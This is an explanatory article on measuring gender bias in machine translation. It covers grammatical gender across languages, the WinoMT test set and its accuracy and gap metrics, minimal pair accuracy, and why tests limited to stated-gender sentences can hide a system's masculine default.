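# Gender bias in machine translation: why tests need ambiguous as well as unambiguous sentences

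## Gender the source states and gender it leaves open

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text or speech, by dedicated systems such as Google Translate or general-purpose language models such as ChatGPT. Gender bias in machine translation is a systematic skew in the gender these systems give to the people a text mentions. A system may refer to an engineer as a man even though the text says "she", or it may make every engineer a man when the text gives no gender. *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 papers on gender in automatic translation and found the problem in every generation of the technology, including large language models.

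A masculine translation is wrong when the source text uses "she", but if the source gives no gender, a masculine translation of that one sentence may be perfectly good, and testers need another way to judge the system. Both cases arise because languages differ in how much they indicate about a person's gender.

### How languages mark a person's gender

Spanish and Italian have grammatical gender, which means they sort nouns into classes, such as masculine and feminine, with which other words in the sentence must agree. The class of a noun like "table" is purely a matter of grammar, but the class of a noun for a person usually follows that person's gender. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026), a set of guidelines for labelling gender in translations, gives the Italian pair "vecchia insegnante" and "vecchio insegnante", an old woman teacher and an old man teacher. The noun is the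 same in both, and only the adjective shows the gender. Translating "I am happy" into Italian also requires a choice between "contenta" for a woman and "contento" for a man.

English nouns have no grammatical gender. Most nouns for people, like "neighbor" or "mechanic", can refer to a person of any gender, and gender shows mainly in "he" and "she" and in a few words such as "actress" or "uncle". Linguists often call English a natural gender language, though some prefer "notional gender" because they think the usage follows cultural ideas about men and women rather than biology.

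In genderless languages, even the pronouns are neutral. *Can Gender-Fair Language Reduce Gender Stereotyping and Discrimination?* places Finnish and Turkish in this group, and Hungarian and Basque also belong there. Hungarian, for example, uses "ő" for both "he" and "she". Speakers can still state a person's gender through their choice of word. In Hungarian, a female doctor can be called a "doktornő", with a suffix meaning "woman". *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) lists Basque words such as "izeba" (aunt) and "andereño" (female schoolteacher).

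A translator working from English or Basque into Spanish has to replace nouns that can refer to a person of any gender with nouns that mostly specify one. Translating into English poses the same problem on a smaller scale. The Finnish "Hän on lääkäri. Hän on sairaanhoitaja" uses the same gender-neutral pronoun twice. Savoldi, Bastings and their co-authors report that in February 2025 both DeepL and Google Translate turned it into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse".

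An experiment from November 2026 supports the idea that the target language's grammar drives these guesses. In *Provenance Loss and Repair in Multilingual Compaction*, Miao, Zhu and Jiang (2026) had five language models translate short English messages into notes in other languages. When the English left the writer's gender open ("I was exhausted") and the note was in Spanish, French, Italian or Portuguese, the models chose one gender (Spanish "agotado" or "agotada") in 74% of cases. Japanese honorifics can mark who is senior to whom but don't have to, and the models added unstated seniority in only 14.5% of the Japanese notes. The comparison is loose because seniority is not gender, but the gap is large. Systems can avoid choosing a gender by using neutral wording or the double form "agotado/a", but they seldom do so unprompted.

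### One sentence in three versions

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduces WinoMT, a test set built from English sentences about occupations. One of these sentences comes in three versions that differ only in one pronoun, and it shows the difference between an error and a choice.

| English source | Spanish with "el mecánico" (masculine) | Spanish with "la mecánica" (feminine) |
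|---|---|---|
| The mechanic called to inform someone that **he** had completed the repair | correct | error |
| The mechanic called to inform someone that **she** had completed the repair | error | correct |
| The mechanic called to inform someone that **they** had completed the repair | permissible | permissible |

The pronoun is the gender cue, the word in the source that shows the mechanic's gender. A natural Spanish translation drops it, and the verb form "había completado" doesn't change with gender, so only the article and the noun show whether the mechanic is a man or a woman. They come at the beginning of the sentence, while the English pronoun comes six words after "mechanic". To get the gender right, a system has to connect the pronoun with the earlier noun. If it fails to, it uses whichever form it usually produces for mechanics.

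Such failures still happen. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from July 2026, when ChatGPT translated into Italian a sentence in which a cook makes soup for a housekeeper "because he helped clean the room". ChatGPT translated "the housekeeper" as the feminine "la governante", just as it did when the pronoun was "she".

A mention of a person is an unambiguous reference if the source text states the person's gender, and an ambiguous reference if nothing in the available source text settles it. These definitions apply to mentions rather than whole sentences because one sentence can contain both kinds. Rescigno and her co-authors discuss an English sentence in which a speaker recalls that many of the women working "with me" had to leave once "they" got married. The speaker's gender is open, but the noun "women" settles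 the gender of "they". Both systems the researchers tested translated "married" as the feminine "sposate" but, a few words later, wrongly used the masculine "li" for the same women.

A related error can occur when the source leaves gender open. One of the same systems translated "you're still dry, you're just being nice" with a feminine word for "dry" and a masculine one for "nice". Either gender would have been acceptable, but both words describe the same person and should have the same gender.

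### How much context counts

The word "available" matters in the definition because the same mention can be ambiguous in one setting and unambiguous in another. *First the worst* (2021) gives the example of a sentence about someone named Calderon that contains no gendered pronoun, though earlier sentences in the document make clear that feminine forms are right for her. The sentence alone permits either gender in German, but a masculine translation is an error when the rest of the document is available. Of the 133 papers in the 2025 review, 118 worked on single sentences. Current language models can read much longer texts, so in ordinary use, context would settle the gender in some cases that these tests treat as ambiguous.

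Speech gives a translation system another kind of context, the speaker's voice. The written sentence "I have become a student" leaves the speaker's gender open, but Italian needs either the feminine "diventata" or the masculine "diventato". *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) tested speech translation systems on sentences like this one, and counted a translation as correct if it matched the gender the speaker identifies with. The more accurate system got 77 to 81% of the feminine terms right and 91 to 94% of the masculine ones, depending on the target language, and the paper traced part of that success to the sound of the voice. But a speaker who says "I" has not stated a gender, and guessing one from pitch can misgender people whose voices do not fit the pattern.

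Researchers disagree about whether a name indicates gender. *Gender, names and other mysteries* (2023) reports that Wang and colleagues argued in 2022 that systems should use a person's name as a proxy for gender when the text has no other marker. The 2023 paper itself rejects a one-to-one link between names and genders. Similarly, Rescigno and her co-authors label names as ambiguous, except those of well-known public figures whose gender is confirmed by outside sources. A sentence whose only gender cue is the name "Maria" will therefore be unambiguous in a test that counts names as cues and ambiguous in one that does not. Miao and colleagues avoided the dispute by using names common to men and women, such as Taylor Lin, and adding "(she/her)" when they wanted the gender stated.

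"They" is harder still. *FairTranslate* (2025), an English-French test set, separates the plural "they" from the inclusive singular "they". It notes that French has a gender-neutral pronoun for each, "iels" for the plural and "iel" for the singular, so a translator has to work out which one the English writer meant. In the mechanic sentence, the writer may not know the mechanic's gender or may not wish to state it. But the mechanic may also be a non-binary person who goes by "they". The pronoun then gives information about gender, and both "el mecánico" and "la mecánica" may misgender the person. Some Spanish speakers avoid this with newer endings, as in "profesore". Research built on WinoMT generally takes "they" to mean that the gender is open. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, for instance, Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2026) count the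 masculine and feminine translations as equally correct. This convention is workable for a test with two genders, but it leaves out non-binary people.

### Masculine default and stereotype preference

When the source gives no cue to a person's gender, a translation system can favor one gender in two ways. It can have a masculine default, using masculine forms for people in general, or a stereotype preference, using whichever gender people popularly associate with an occupation or trait. The invented figures below show two systems that each translate ten ambiguous sentences per occupation.

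| Occupation | System A: masculine / feminine | System B: masculine / feminine |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| Mechanic | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| Nurse | 10 / 0 | 0 / 10 |
| Receptionist | 10 / 0 | 0 / 10 |
| All four | 40 / 0 | 20 / 20 |

System A has a pure masculine default, and System B has a pure stereotype preference. They are indistinguishable on engineers and mechanics because both use masculine forms. In the totals, System B looks perfectly balanced, and its stereotyping shows only when the figures are broken down by occupation.

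Real systems mix the two. Murillo and colleagues put gender-neutral Basque sentences through 15 systems and found that all of them favoured masculine forms in Spanish and French. The clearest case was housekeepers, the occupation that the systems most consistently over-represented as masculine, even though women make up 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque employment figures. That looks like System A, but nurses were the one occupation that several systems made mostly feminine, a trace of System B. The stereotypes are plainer in translation from English into Greek. *Assumed Identities* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) describes Google Translate giving masculine forms to chief executives, doctors and plumbers and feminine ones to nurses, secretaries and cleaners.

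A single translation can't show any of this. A system that picked masculine and feminine forms with equal chance would still write "el mecánico" for the "they" sentence half the time, so one such output is not evidence of bias. Ten masculine translations out of ten separate mechanic sentences would occur by luck only about once in a thousand attempts, which makes luck a poor explanation. Rescigno and colleagues reserve "error" for a translation that contradicts a stated gender. They use "bias" for gendered translations of ambiguous references, where only a lopsided total counts against the system. In their Italian test, the translation model TowerInstruct gave 215 ambiguous references a masculine form and 35 a feminine one. An even split is not the only possible standard, since most mechanics are men.

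A masculine default can be grammatically correct. In French and Portuguese, the masculine plural is the standard form for mixed or unknown groups, so "les médecins sont arrivés" can report the arrival of doctors of any gender, as *Data From the NeFeLaE Project* explains. This partly justifies a system that defaults to the masculine, since it follows the usage of the texts it learned from. But according to *Can gender-fair language modify vocational representations?*, extensive psycholinguistic research has found that masculine forms meant generically lead readers to think of men first.

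### The harms

Researchers attribute somewhat different harms to wrong gender and to one-sided defaults. Conti and colleagues write that when a system misgenders a speaker, that person has to spend time correcting the output, and genders other than the masculine disappear from view. The burden falls on women and on people who do not conform to gender norms. The concern with one-sided defaults is their cumulative effect. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues argue that occupational patterns in translation make the division of jobs between men and women seem natural, and so influence hiring, career hopes and pay. The evidence for this influence is indirect. Psychologists have found that women who read exclusively masculine wording feel they belong less and identify less with the occupation named, but these findings are about the wording itself, and nobody has traced a hiring decision back to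 a translation system.

In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) asked 88 people to correct Google Translate output so that the people mentioned came out as women in one version and as men in another. For 250 sentences whose English stated the gender, professional translators into Italian needed 2 hours 58 minutes for the feminine versions and 2 hours 11 minutes for the masculine ones, so the feminine versions took 36% longer. For 250 sentences that left the gender open, they needed 2 hours 38 minutes for the feminine versions and 57 minutes for the masculine ones. Google Translate's masculine forms were not mistakes in those sentences, but a woman correcting a translation of her own biography would have needed nearly three times as long as a man.

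## How translations are scored when the source states the gender

If an English sentence calls a mechanic "she", a Spanish translation has to refer to the mechanic as a woman, and a computer can check whether it does. Stanovsky and colleagues built WinoMT in 2019 to run this check on thousands of sentences. WinoMT was the first test set made for gender bias in machine translation, and researchers still use its sentences and scoring in 2026.

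### The sentences in WinoMT

The sentences come from two older English test sets, Winogender and WinoBias, which were designed to test whether software can tell which person a pronoun refers to. Each sentence mentions two people and has a pronoun that refers to one of them. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", the doctor needs help, so "her" shows that the doctor is a woman. Human readers agree on about 95% of such sentences.

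WinoMT has 3,888 sentences. The pronoun is masculine in 1,826 of them, feminine in 1,822 and a neutral "they" in 240. Most sentences also have a label for whether the pronoun fits the occupation's stereotype, which the researchers judged by US labour statistics. A nurse who is "she" is stereotypical, and one who is "he" is anti-stereotypical. There are 1,584 sentences of each kind. The remaining 720 have no stereotype label. In *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Costa-jussà, Escolano and colleagues (2020) call these "neutral" as well, although 480 of them contain a masculine or feminine pronoun. Below, "neutral" means only the 240 sentences with "they".

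Scoring takes four steps:

1. The translation system translates all the sentences into a language with grammatical gender, such as Spanish.
2. A program called fast_align matches the words of each English sentence with the words of its translation, and so finds the Spanish for "the doctor".
3. A program for grammatical analysis determines whether the Spanish is masculine ("el doctor") or feminine ("la doctora").
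4. The translation counts as correct if this gender agrees with the English pronoun.

Nobody has to translate the sentences by hand or read the output, so Stanovsky and colleagues could test four commercial systems and two academic ones, and cover eight target languages. The scores are somewhat noisy, because both programs make mistakes, and a translation in which the analysis finds no gender counts as wrong.

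The score depends only on the gender the translation gives the person the pronoun refers to. The doctor sentence doesn't state the nurse's gender, so a system could translate every such nurse as a woman without losing a point.

### Accuracy and two gaps

The main result is gender accuracy, the share of test references translated with the gender that the source states. Two other figures show which kinds of references have more errors. Delta-G (ΔG) is the score for masculine references minus the score for feminine ones, and Delta-S (ΔS) is the score for stereotypical references minus the score for anti-stereotypical ones. Higher values indicate stronger bias.

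Both gaps use a score called F1 rather than plain accuracy. F1 penalises a system for failing to use a gender where it belongs and also for using it where it does not belong. For each gender, the formula is:

F1 = 2 × correct translations in that gender ÷ (references that should have that gender + references that received it)

The invented figures below are for a system that translates 200 sentences, half with "he" and half with "she".

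| Correct translations | Stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with "he" | 50 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 90 of 100 |
| Sentences with "she" | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Both | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 140 of 200 |

Gender accuracy is 140 out of 200, or 70%. The system used masculine forms 140 times, for 90 men and 50 women, so the masculine F1 is 2 × 90 ÷ (100 + 140), or 75%. It used feminine forms 60 times, for 50 women and 10 men, so the feminine F1 is 2 × 50 ÷ (100 + 60), or 62.5%. ΔG is the difference between the two F1 scores, 12.5 points. One way to compute ΔS is to average the masculine and feminine F1 within each column, which gives 89.9% for the stereotypical sentences and 45.1% for the anti-stereotypical ones, a gap of about 45 points.

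A system that gets 90% of the men right but only 50% of the women has a ΔG of just 12.5, because the 50 women translated with masculine forms lower both the masculine and the feminine score. Each counts as a missing feminine form and as a wrong masculine one. Costa-jussà and colleagues describe ΔG differently, as the difference between correctly translated masculine and feminine references, which gives the same system a ΔG of 40. Figures from two papers are comparable only if both calculated the gap in the same way.

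### Results from 2019

These are four of the results that Stanovsky and colleagues published for translation from English.

| System and target language | Gender accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate, Italian | 39.6% | 32.9 | 21.5 |
| Google Translate, Spanish | 53.1% | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Google Translate, French | 63.6% | 6.4 | 26.7 |
| Microsoft Translator, German | 74.1% | 0.0 | 30.2 |

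Microsoft's German result was the most accurate in the study, and it had no gap between men and women. But its ΔS was 30.2, larger than Google's in any of the other three rows. The system did equally well on men and women overall because it did well on men in some occupations and on women in others. A system can therefore have a ΔG of zero and still stereotype heavily. ΔS was above zero for every system in every language.

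One such error came from Google's Spanish translation of a sentence about a janitor who dislikes a baker "because she always messes up the kitchen". Google Translate made the baker a man, "el panadero", but translated the pronoun as "ella" (she), so the noun and pronoun disagree in gender. When the researchers changed "the baker" to "the pretty baker", the system switched to the feminine "la panadera bonita". They repeated this across WinoMT, adding "pretty" for women and "handsome" for men, and Google's accuracy rose from 53.1 to 63.5% in Spanish and from 37.7 to 48.9% in Russian. The pronoun already gave the gender, so the adjectives added no new information about it. They helped because they introduced a second stereotype, which counteracted the one about the occupation.

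WinoMT's sentences are artificial, so *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation* (Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky, 2021) applied the same scoring to BUG, a set of 108,000 natural sentences from Wikipedia and research papers. Average accuracy was 69.9%, compared with 47.6% in the earlier work, because natural text mentions more men and has more stereotypical cases. However, ΔG and ΔS were about as large as before.

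### When a stereotype overrides the pronoun

More recent figures for English–Italian separate the two kinds of bias more clearly than ΔG and ΔS do. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy for each combination of pronoun and stereotype in six systems. Three of them, OPUS-MT, NLLB-200 and mBART, are encoder-decoder models, in which one part of the network reads the source text and another writes the translation. The other three are language models of the kind behind chatbots. Llama2 is a general-purpose model, TowerBase is Llama2 further trained on multilingual text, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase further trained on translation instructions. All six are small by the standards of 2026.

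| System | "She", occupation associated with women | "She", occupation associated with men | "He", occupation associated with men | "He", occupation associated with women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 34.1% | 9.2% | 77.3% | 59.1% |
| NLLB-200 | 62.5% | 24.2% | 87.4% | 70.4% |
| mBART | 61.0% | 35.9% | 92.2% | 71.9% |
| Llama2 | 39.5% | 9.9% | 90.2% | 70.2% |
| TowerBase | 41.9% | 8.4% | 88.5% | 64.7% |
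| TowerInstruct | 65.4% | 40.9% | 86.5% | 58.4% |

TowerInstruct gave the correct gender for 65.4% of the women in occupations associated with women, such as librarian, but only 40.9% in occupations associated with men, such as mechanic. "She" is an equally clear cue in both, so the occupation would make no difference if the system relied on the pronoun alone. The gap of 24.5 points means that the stereotype often overrode the gender stated in the source. Accuracy for "he" also fell, from 86.5% in occupations associated with men to 58.4% in those associated with women. Vocabulary may explain part of both gaps, since some Italian job titles are rare in one gender.

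The masculine default also appears when the source states the gender. When the source used "she" for someone in a stereotypically female job, such as librarian, Llama2 produced a feminine form in only 39.5% of cases. When the source used "he" for someone in such a job, against the stereotype, Llama2 produced the correct masculine form in 70.2% of cases. Some of the translations counted as wrong are ones in which the analysis found no gender, but there are too few of these to explain the difference.

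Training on translation instructions raised accuracy for women but lowered it for men. Over the whole of WinoMT, Llama2 translated the gender correctly for 23.3% of the women and 80.8% of the men, while TowerInstruct, which had this training, did so for 52.0% of the women and 72.9% of the men. Overall accuracy rose from 48.9% to 58.6%, but that figure doesn't show the nearly eight-point drop for men, or whether TowerInstruct had become better at following the pronoun or had simply begun to use feminine forms more often.

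### What happens to the sentences with "they"

The overall figures conceal something else. Llama2's 80.8% is a share of 1,826 sentences and its 23.3% a share of 1,822, and together they come to about 1,900 correct translations. Dividing by the 3,648 sentences that have a masculine or feminine pronoun gives 52.1%, but the published figure is 48.9%. The published figure results only if one divides by all 3,888 sentences and counts every neutral one as wrong:

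(0.808 × 1,826 + 0.233 × 1,822) ÷ 3,888 = 48.9%

This is a calculation from the published figures, and Manna and colleagues do not mention the point. The calculation matches the overall accuracy of all six systems to the decimal, and rounding allows for at most about five correct neutral sentences out of 240 for each system. The instructions for the WinoMT code are consistent with this result. Stanovsky and colleagues take the general accuracy from a file of the whole set, and the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical figures from separate files. Those files have no neutral sentences, so the problem does not affect those two figures.

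An earlier experiment treated "neutral" as a third gender with its own correct translation. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2020), in *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It*, made a version of WinoMT with "they", "them" or "their" in all 1,826 sentences. If a trainer was "they", both "el entrenador" and "la entrenadora" counted as errors. The paper's ordinary translation systems scored 2.7% in German and 4.2% in Spanish, and their correct answers were all for people whom the English calls "someone" or similar. This scoring suited the paper's purpose, which was to teach systems new gender-neutral endings, but in a general accuracy score it marks as wrong a translation that most readers would accept.

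A system that gave every man and woman the right gender, but used ordinary masculine or feminine forms for the neutral sentences, would score 93.8% on the English–Italian test. A system that used masculine forms for everyone would score 47.0%. Llama2 scored barely above that, at 48.9%, and OPUS-MT scored below it, at 42.6%, which is possible because undetected genders also count as errors. The neutral sentences don't change the ranking of the six systems, since all six get the same 240 wrong.

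The sentences with "they" are the only ones in WinoMT that leave the scored person's gender open. A system gets the same score whether it makes all 240 people men, divides them evenly between men and women, or follows the stereotype every time. Manna and colleagues deal with "they" separately, through a measure called Prior Bias that counts masculine and feminine forms instead of marking them right or wrong.

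### Minimal Pair Accuracy

When the source states the gender, a correct translation does not prove that the system used that cue. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an analyst who consults a librarian "because she knows a lot about books". A system that always translates "librarian" as "la bibliotecaria" will get this right even if it ignores the pronoun. Changing "she" to "he" and translating the sentence again tests whether the system uses the cue.

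A minimal pair is two sentences that differ only in the gender cue. Minimal Pair Accuracy (MPA) is the share of pairs in which a system gets the gender right in both sentences. Manna and colleagues formed the pairs by matching WinoMT's stereotypical sentences with their anti-stereotypical versions. The system that always writes "la bibliotecaria" has a gender accuracy of 50% on the librarian pair but an MPA of zero. A system that chose gender at random would also have an accuracy of 50%, but its MPA would be 25%.

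The table below compares MPA with gender accuracy on all of WinoMT. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy for stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

| System | Gender accuracy | MPA (both right) | Exactly one right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 42.6% | 6.1% | about 78% | about 16% |
| NLLB-200 | 57.0% | 30.2% | about 62% | about 8% |
| mBART | 60.9% | 38.5% | about 54% | about 8% |
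| Llama2 | 48.9% | 13.1% | about 79% | about 8% |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6% | 36.7% | about 52% | about 11% |

OPUS-MT and Llama2 scored below random guessing. Guessing solves some pairs by luck, while a system that always uses the same gendered form for an occupation solves almost none, so scores this low suggest that both systems tend to stick to one form per occupation. Each got one sentence right and the other wrong in more than three quarters of the pairs, so most of their correct translations are no evidence that they used the pronoun. TowerInstruct's MPA is nearly three times Llama2's, which shows that it follows the pronoun more often, something its accuracy had left unclear. It still does so in only a little over a third of the pairs.

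Occupations associated with women made up 82% of the pairs that OPUS-MT solved, 69% for NLLB-200 and 62% for mBART. All three systems solved the librarian pair, but none ever produced "la meccanica" for a mechanic referred to as "she". The systems seem able to use the masculine form for any occupation, so "he" can lead to it even for a librarian, but "she" has an effect mainly where the system already tends to use feminine forms. TowerInstruct does not have this imbalance, as occupations associated with women made up almost exactly half of the pairs it solved.

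An experiment by Manna and colleagues in November 2026 supports this explanation. Language models contain hundreds of attention heads, components that let the processing of one word draw on other words in the text. The researchers found the heads that attended most to the pronoun while a model was producing the occupation, and switched them off. They used only pairs that the model had solved. Without 4 of its 1,024 heads, TowerInstruct changed its preference from the feminine to the masculine Italian article in 74.3% of the sentences with "she", but from masculine to feminine in only 9.5% of those with "he". Switching off randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Feminine forms therefore depended on this connection to the pronoun far more than masculine forms did. The researchers caution that information about masculine pronouns may reach the translation by another route.

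A system that gave the pronoun's gender to everyone in the sentence would solve every pair, so MPA, like gender accuracy, can't reveal this error. Saunders and colleagues found that this can happen when they briefly trained an English–German system on simple sentences with one person each, such as "the trainer finished her work". Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 82.3%, but the share of sentences in which the other person also received the pronoun's gender rose by 27.4 points. The other person now matched the pronoun more often than the person it referred to did. Training on sentences about two people, with a tag to mark each person's gender, avoided most of this problem. In a test where the scored person also had a tag, accuracy was 77.4%, and the other person's match with the pronoun rose by only 1.1 points.

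Manna and colleagues checked their three language models for the same fault. In one of the attention heads that respond most to "she", TowerInstruct gave the pronoun a weight of 0.19 when translating the word for the person it refers to, and 0.04 when translating the word for the other person. This suggests that the model distinguishes between the two people, although attention weights are only indirect evidence of what determines a translation.

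In the newest MPA results, from November 2026, Manna and colleagues reported much higher scores for TowerPlus, a later model tuned for translation. It solved 64.3% of the pairs in Italian, 70.5% in French, 79.9% in German and 87.0% in Spanish. Gemma2, the general-purpose model on which TowerPlus is based, solved between 10.2% and 23.9%.

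## Why that score cannot show what a system assumes by default

A system can treat every person of unstated gender as a man without lowering its WinoMT score. Renduchintala and Williams (2022) accepted that limit in *Investigating Failures of Automatic Translation in the Case of Unambiguous Gender*. They argued that gender bias is much easier to measure when every test sentence states the gender, and they built their test set that way.

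### The case for testing only stated gender

A Spanish translation of "My sister is a carpenter" that makes her a man is wrong, even if most carpenters are men and masculine forms are customarily used for people in general. Renduchintala and Williams suspected that sentences that leave gender ambiguous make systems look more capable than they are, since either gender could be correct.

They even count WinoMT as an ambiguous test, apparently because its sentences rely on the reader's common sense. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", "her" could grammatically refer to a third woman the sentence doesn't mention. "My nurse is a good father" has only one reading, since the nurse and the father must be the same person.

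Renduchintala and Williams wrote a grammar of 82 rules to produce many sentences of this kind. It combines an occupation with a gender cue, either a pronoun or a family word such as "mother" or "nephew", and sometimes adds a stereotyped adjective. Their three sets range from 1,536 to 1,800,006 sentences. They tested four translation systems on 20 target languages, using programs much like WinoMT's to find the gender of the translated occupation.

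No system got more than 74% right in any language. The best of the four, the larger version of the multilingual system M2M-100, ranged from 74% in Portuguese to 44% in Urdu. Its accuracy on feminine cues was around 40% in most languages. In German, its accuracy fell by 13 points when a man had an occupation associated with women, and by 31 points when a woman had one associated with men. These figures are now out of date, but they showed that systems with good general scores could fail at an elementary task.

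One part of the experiment shows that sentences with a stated gender can reveal a default. Renduchintala and Williams invented occupations, such as "nurson" and "plumbervist", that should have no stereotype. The system still did better with masculine cues than with feminine ones. With no stereotype to explain the difference, the most likely cause is a general preference for masculine forms, although an invented word may look masculine in the target language.

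Later tests also leave out ambiguous input. *MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022) measures gender accuracy only for people whose gender the text makes explicit, because ambiguous input has several valid translations. Its sentences come from Wikipedia, and some need the preceding text to make the gender clear. In one, a librarian "is then run over by a car", and only the sentence before shows that the librarian is a man. Three commercial systems got between 50.5% and 61.3% of such sentences right across eight target languages.

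*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) combines 12 datasets into one fairness score for language models. The translation part is the accuracy on WinoMT's stereotypical sentences minus the accuracy on its anti-stereotypical ones. Ambiguous references don't affect this difference. For chatbots, by contrast, the researchers used only questions whose context leaves the answer open, because they expected models to rely on stereotypes most there.

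### How a default disappears from the score

A simple model shows how much such scores can reveal. It is an illustration and not a description of how any real system works. Suppose that a system follows the gender cue with probability c. When it doesn't follow the cue, it uses a masculine form with probability m and a feminine form otherwise. Its accuracy is then:

- on masculine references: c + (1 − c)m
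- on feminine references: c + (1 − c)(1 − m)

If the test has equal numbers of men and women, the average accuracy is (1 + c) ÷ 2. It doesn't depend on the default, m, because for every man the system gets right by defaulting to masculine forms, it gets one woman wrong, on average. The gap between the accuracies for men and women is (1 − c)(2m − 1).

An ambiguous sentence has no cue, so the system always uses its default. Masculine forms then lead feminine ones by m − (1 − m), or 2m − 1. On unambiguous sentences, the system uses its default only when it misses the cue, so the gap is this lead multiplied by the share of cues it misses. The table gives this gap for three invented systems.

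| | Weak system, masculine default (c = 0.2, m = 0.95) | Strong system, masculine default (c = 0.9, m = 0.95) | Strong system, no default (c = 0.9, m = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, masculine references | 96% | 99.5% | 95% |
| Accuracy, feminine references | 24% | 90.5% | 95% |
| Average accuracy | 60% | 95% | 95% |
| Gap | 72 points | 9 points | 0 points |
| Ambiguous sentences, masculine / feminine | 95 / 5 | 95 / 5 | 50 / 50 |

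When the source leaves gender open, the first two systems make the same choices, and both favor masculine forms over feminine ones by 90 points. But the accuracy gap falls from 72 points in the first system to 9 in the second, which looks like a large reduction in bias. The two strong systems have the same average accuracy, although one translates 95% of people with no stated gender as men and the other translates half of them as men. Minimal pairs hardly distinguish these two systems either, since both solve about 90% of the pairs if success on one sentence of a pair doesn't depend on success on the other.

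Unambiguous tests can therefore reveal a default in a weak system, but they reveal less of it as the system improves. Current systems are approaching the point where these tests no longer reveal it. TowerPlus, for example, solved 87% of the Spanish minimal pairs, which is close to the strong systems in the table.

Under the same model, a system that completely ignored the earlier sentence in MT-GenEval would have a c of zero and score 50% on average, whatever its default. Many of the commercial systems scored only slightly above 50%, which is good evidence that they made little use of context. Their scores don't show whether they translated most people as men, followed stereotypes or chose at random.

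For HALF, the relevant default is a stereotype preference. If a system that misses the cue follows the stereotype with probability s, the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences is (1 − c)(2s − 1), the same formula with a different letter. In Spanish, Mekky and colleagues found a gap of 39.1 points for Llama 8B, a small open model, and 12.1 points for OpenAI's o4-mini. The smaller gap could reflect weaker stereotypes or better use of cues. The formula gives the same two gaps if s is 0.95 for both models, but Llama 8B follows 57% of the cues and o4-mini follows 87%. O4-mini would then be rated as fairer on HALF even if both models treated ambiguous sentences the same way.

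### Estimating the default from the errors

A defender of unambiguous tests could reply that even a strong system makes some mistakes, and that its default determines their direction. In the model, m equals the error rate on feminine references divided by the sum of the feminine and masculine error rates. The strong system with a masculine default gets 9.5% of feminine references and 0.5% of masculine references wrong, so dividing 9.5 by 10 recovers its m of 0.95.

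Psychologists use this reasoning to study stereotypes. *Racial bias in implicit danger associations generalizes to older male targets* (Lundberg, Neel and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which American students saw a man's face for a fifth of a second and then had to identify an object as a gun or a tool. They mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face than after a white one. The researchers then used process dissociation to separate controlled responding, the equivalent of c, from an automatic tendency, the equivalent of m, and found that the racial bias lay entirely in the automatic part.

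The equations appear in *Executive function underlies both perspective selection and calculation*, a study of how people judge what someone else can see. The controlled part is the share of correct answers when both processes favour the same response, minus the share of wrong answers when they conflict. The automatic part is the share of wrong answers when they conflict, divided by one minus the controlled part. If masculine cues are the case where the processes agree and feminine cues the case where they conflict, these are the formulas for c and m.

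Applied to the WinoMT accuracies that Manna and colleagues published for Italian, the method gives these rough estimates:

| System | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women | Estimated c | Estimated m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 80.8% | 23.3% | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| TowerInstruct | 72.9% | 52.0% | 0.25 | 0.64 |

On this reading, training on translation instructions made TowerInstruct follow the pronoun more often than Llama2 did, and lean less towards masculine forms when it missed the pronoun.

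The estimates depend on several assumptions, including that the system uses masculine and feminine cues equally well. Suppose a system with no default follows 90% of the masculine cues but only 72% of the feminine ones. It gets 95% of the men and 86% of the women right, the same 9-point gap as the strong system with a heavy masculine default. The assumption is doubtful in practice, since Manna and colleagues found that "she" had an effect mainly with occupations for which a system already tended to use feminine forms.

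The method also assumes that a system behaves the same way when it misses a cue as when there is none, which may not hold. In the Italian test by Rescigno and colleagues, TowerInstruct used a masculine form for 86% of the ambiguous references that it translated with a gender, well above the 64% estimated from its errors. The two tests use different sentences, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that such an estimate may be far from what a system does when a sentence gives no gender cue.

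Other words in a sentence can also hint at gender, and the model does not account for them. Currey and colleagues trained systems that process one sentence at a time, so the systems could not use cues in the previous sentence. They still scored between 62.5% and 66.7%, and the researchers think the systems may have relied on words that tend to occur with one gender. After extra training on data that balanced men and women, the scores fell slightly, in German from 66.7% to 65.5%. Currey and colleagues suggest that the lower score could indicate a less stereotyped system, in which case the extra training reduced both stereotyping and accuracy.

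Finally, the model leaves out neutral translations and cases in which the analysis finds no gender, and these distort both estimates.

Even if every assumption held, an accurate system would make too few errors to give a reliable estimate of its default. On a balanced set of 2,000 sentences, a system that follows 90% of the cues makes about 100 errors. One that follows 99% makes about 10, and a few mistakes by the program that identifies gender could outweigh them. A set of 2,000 ambiguous sentences provides up to 2,000 choices from which to estimate the default, however good the system is.

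### Does a test need a right answer?

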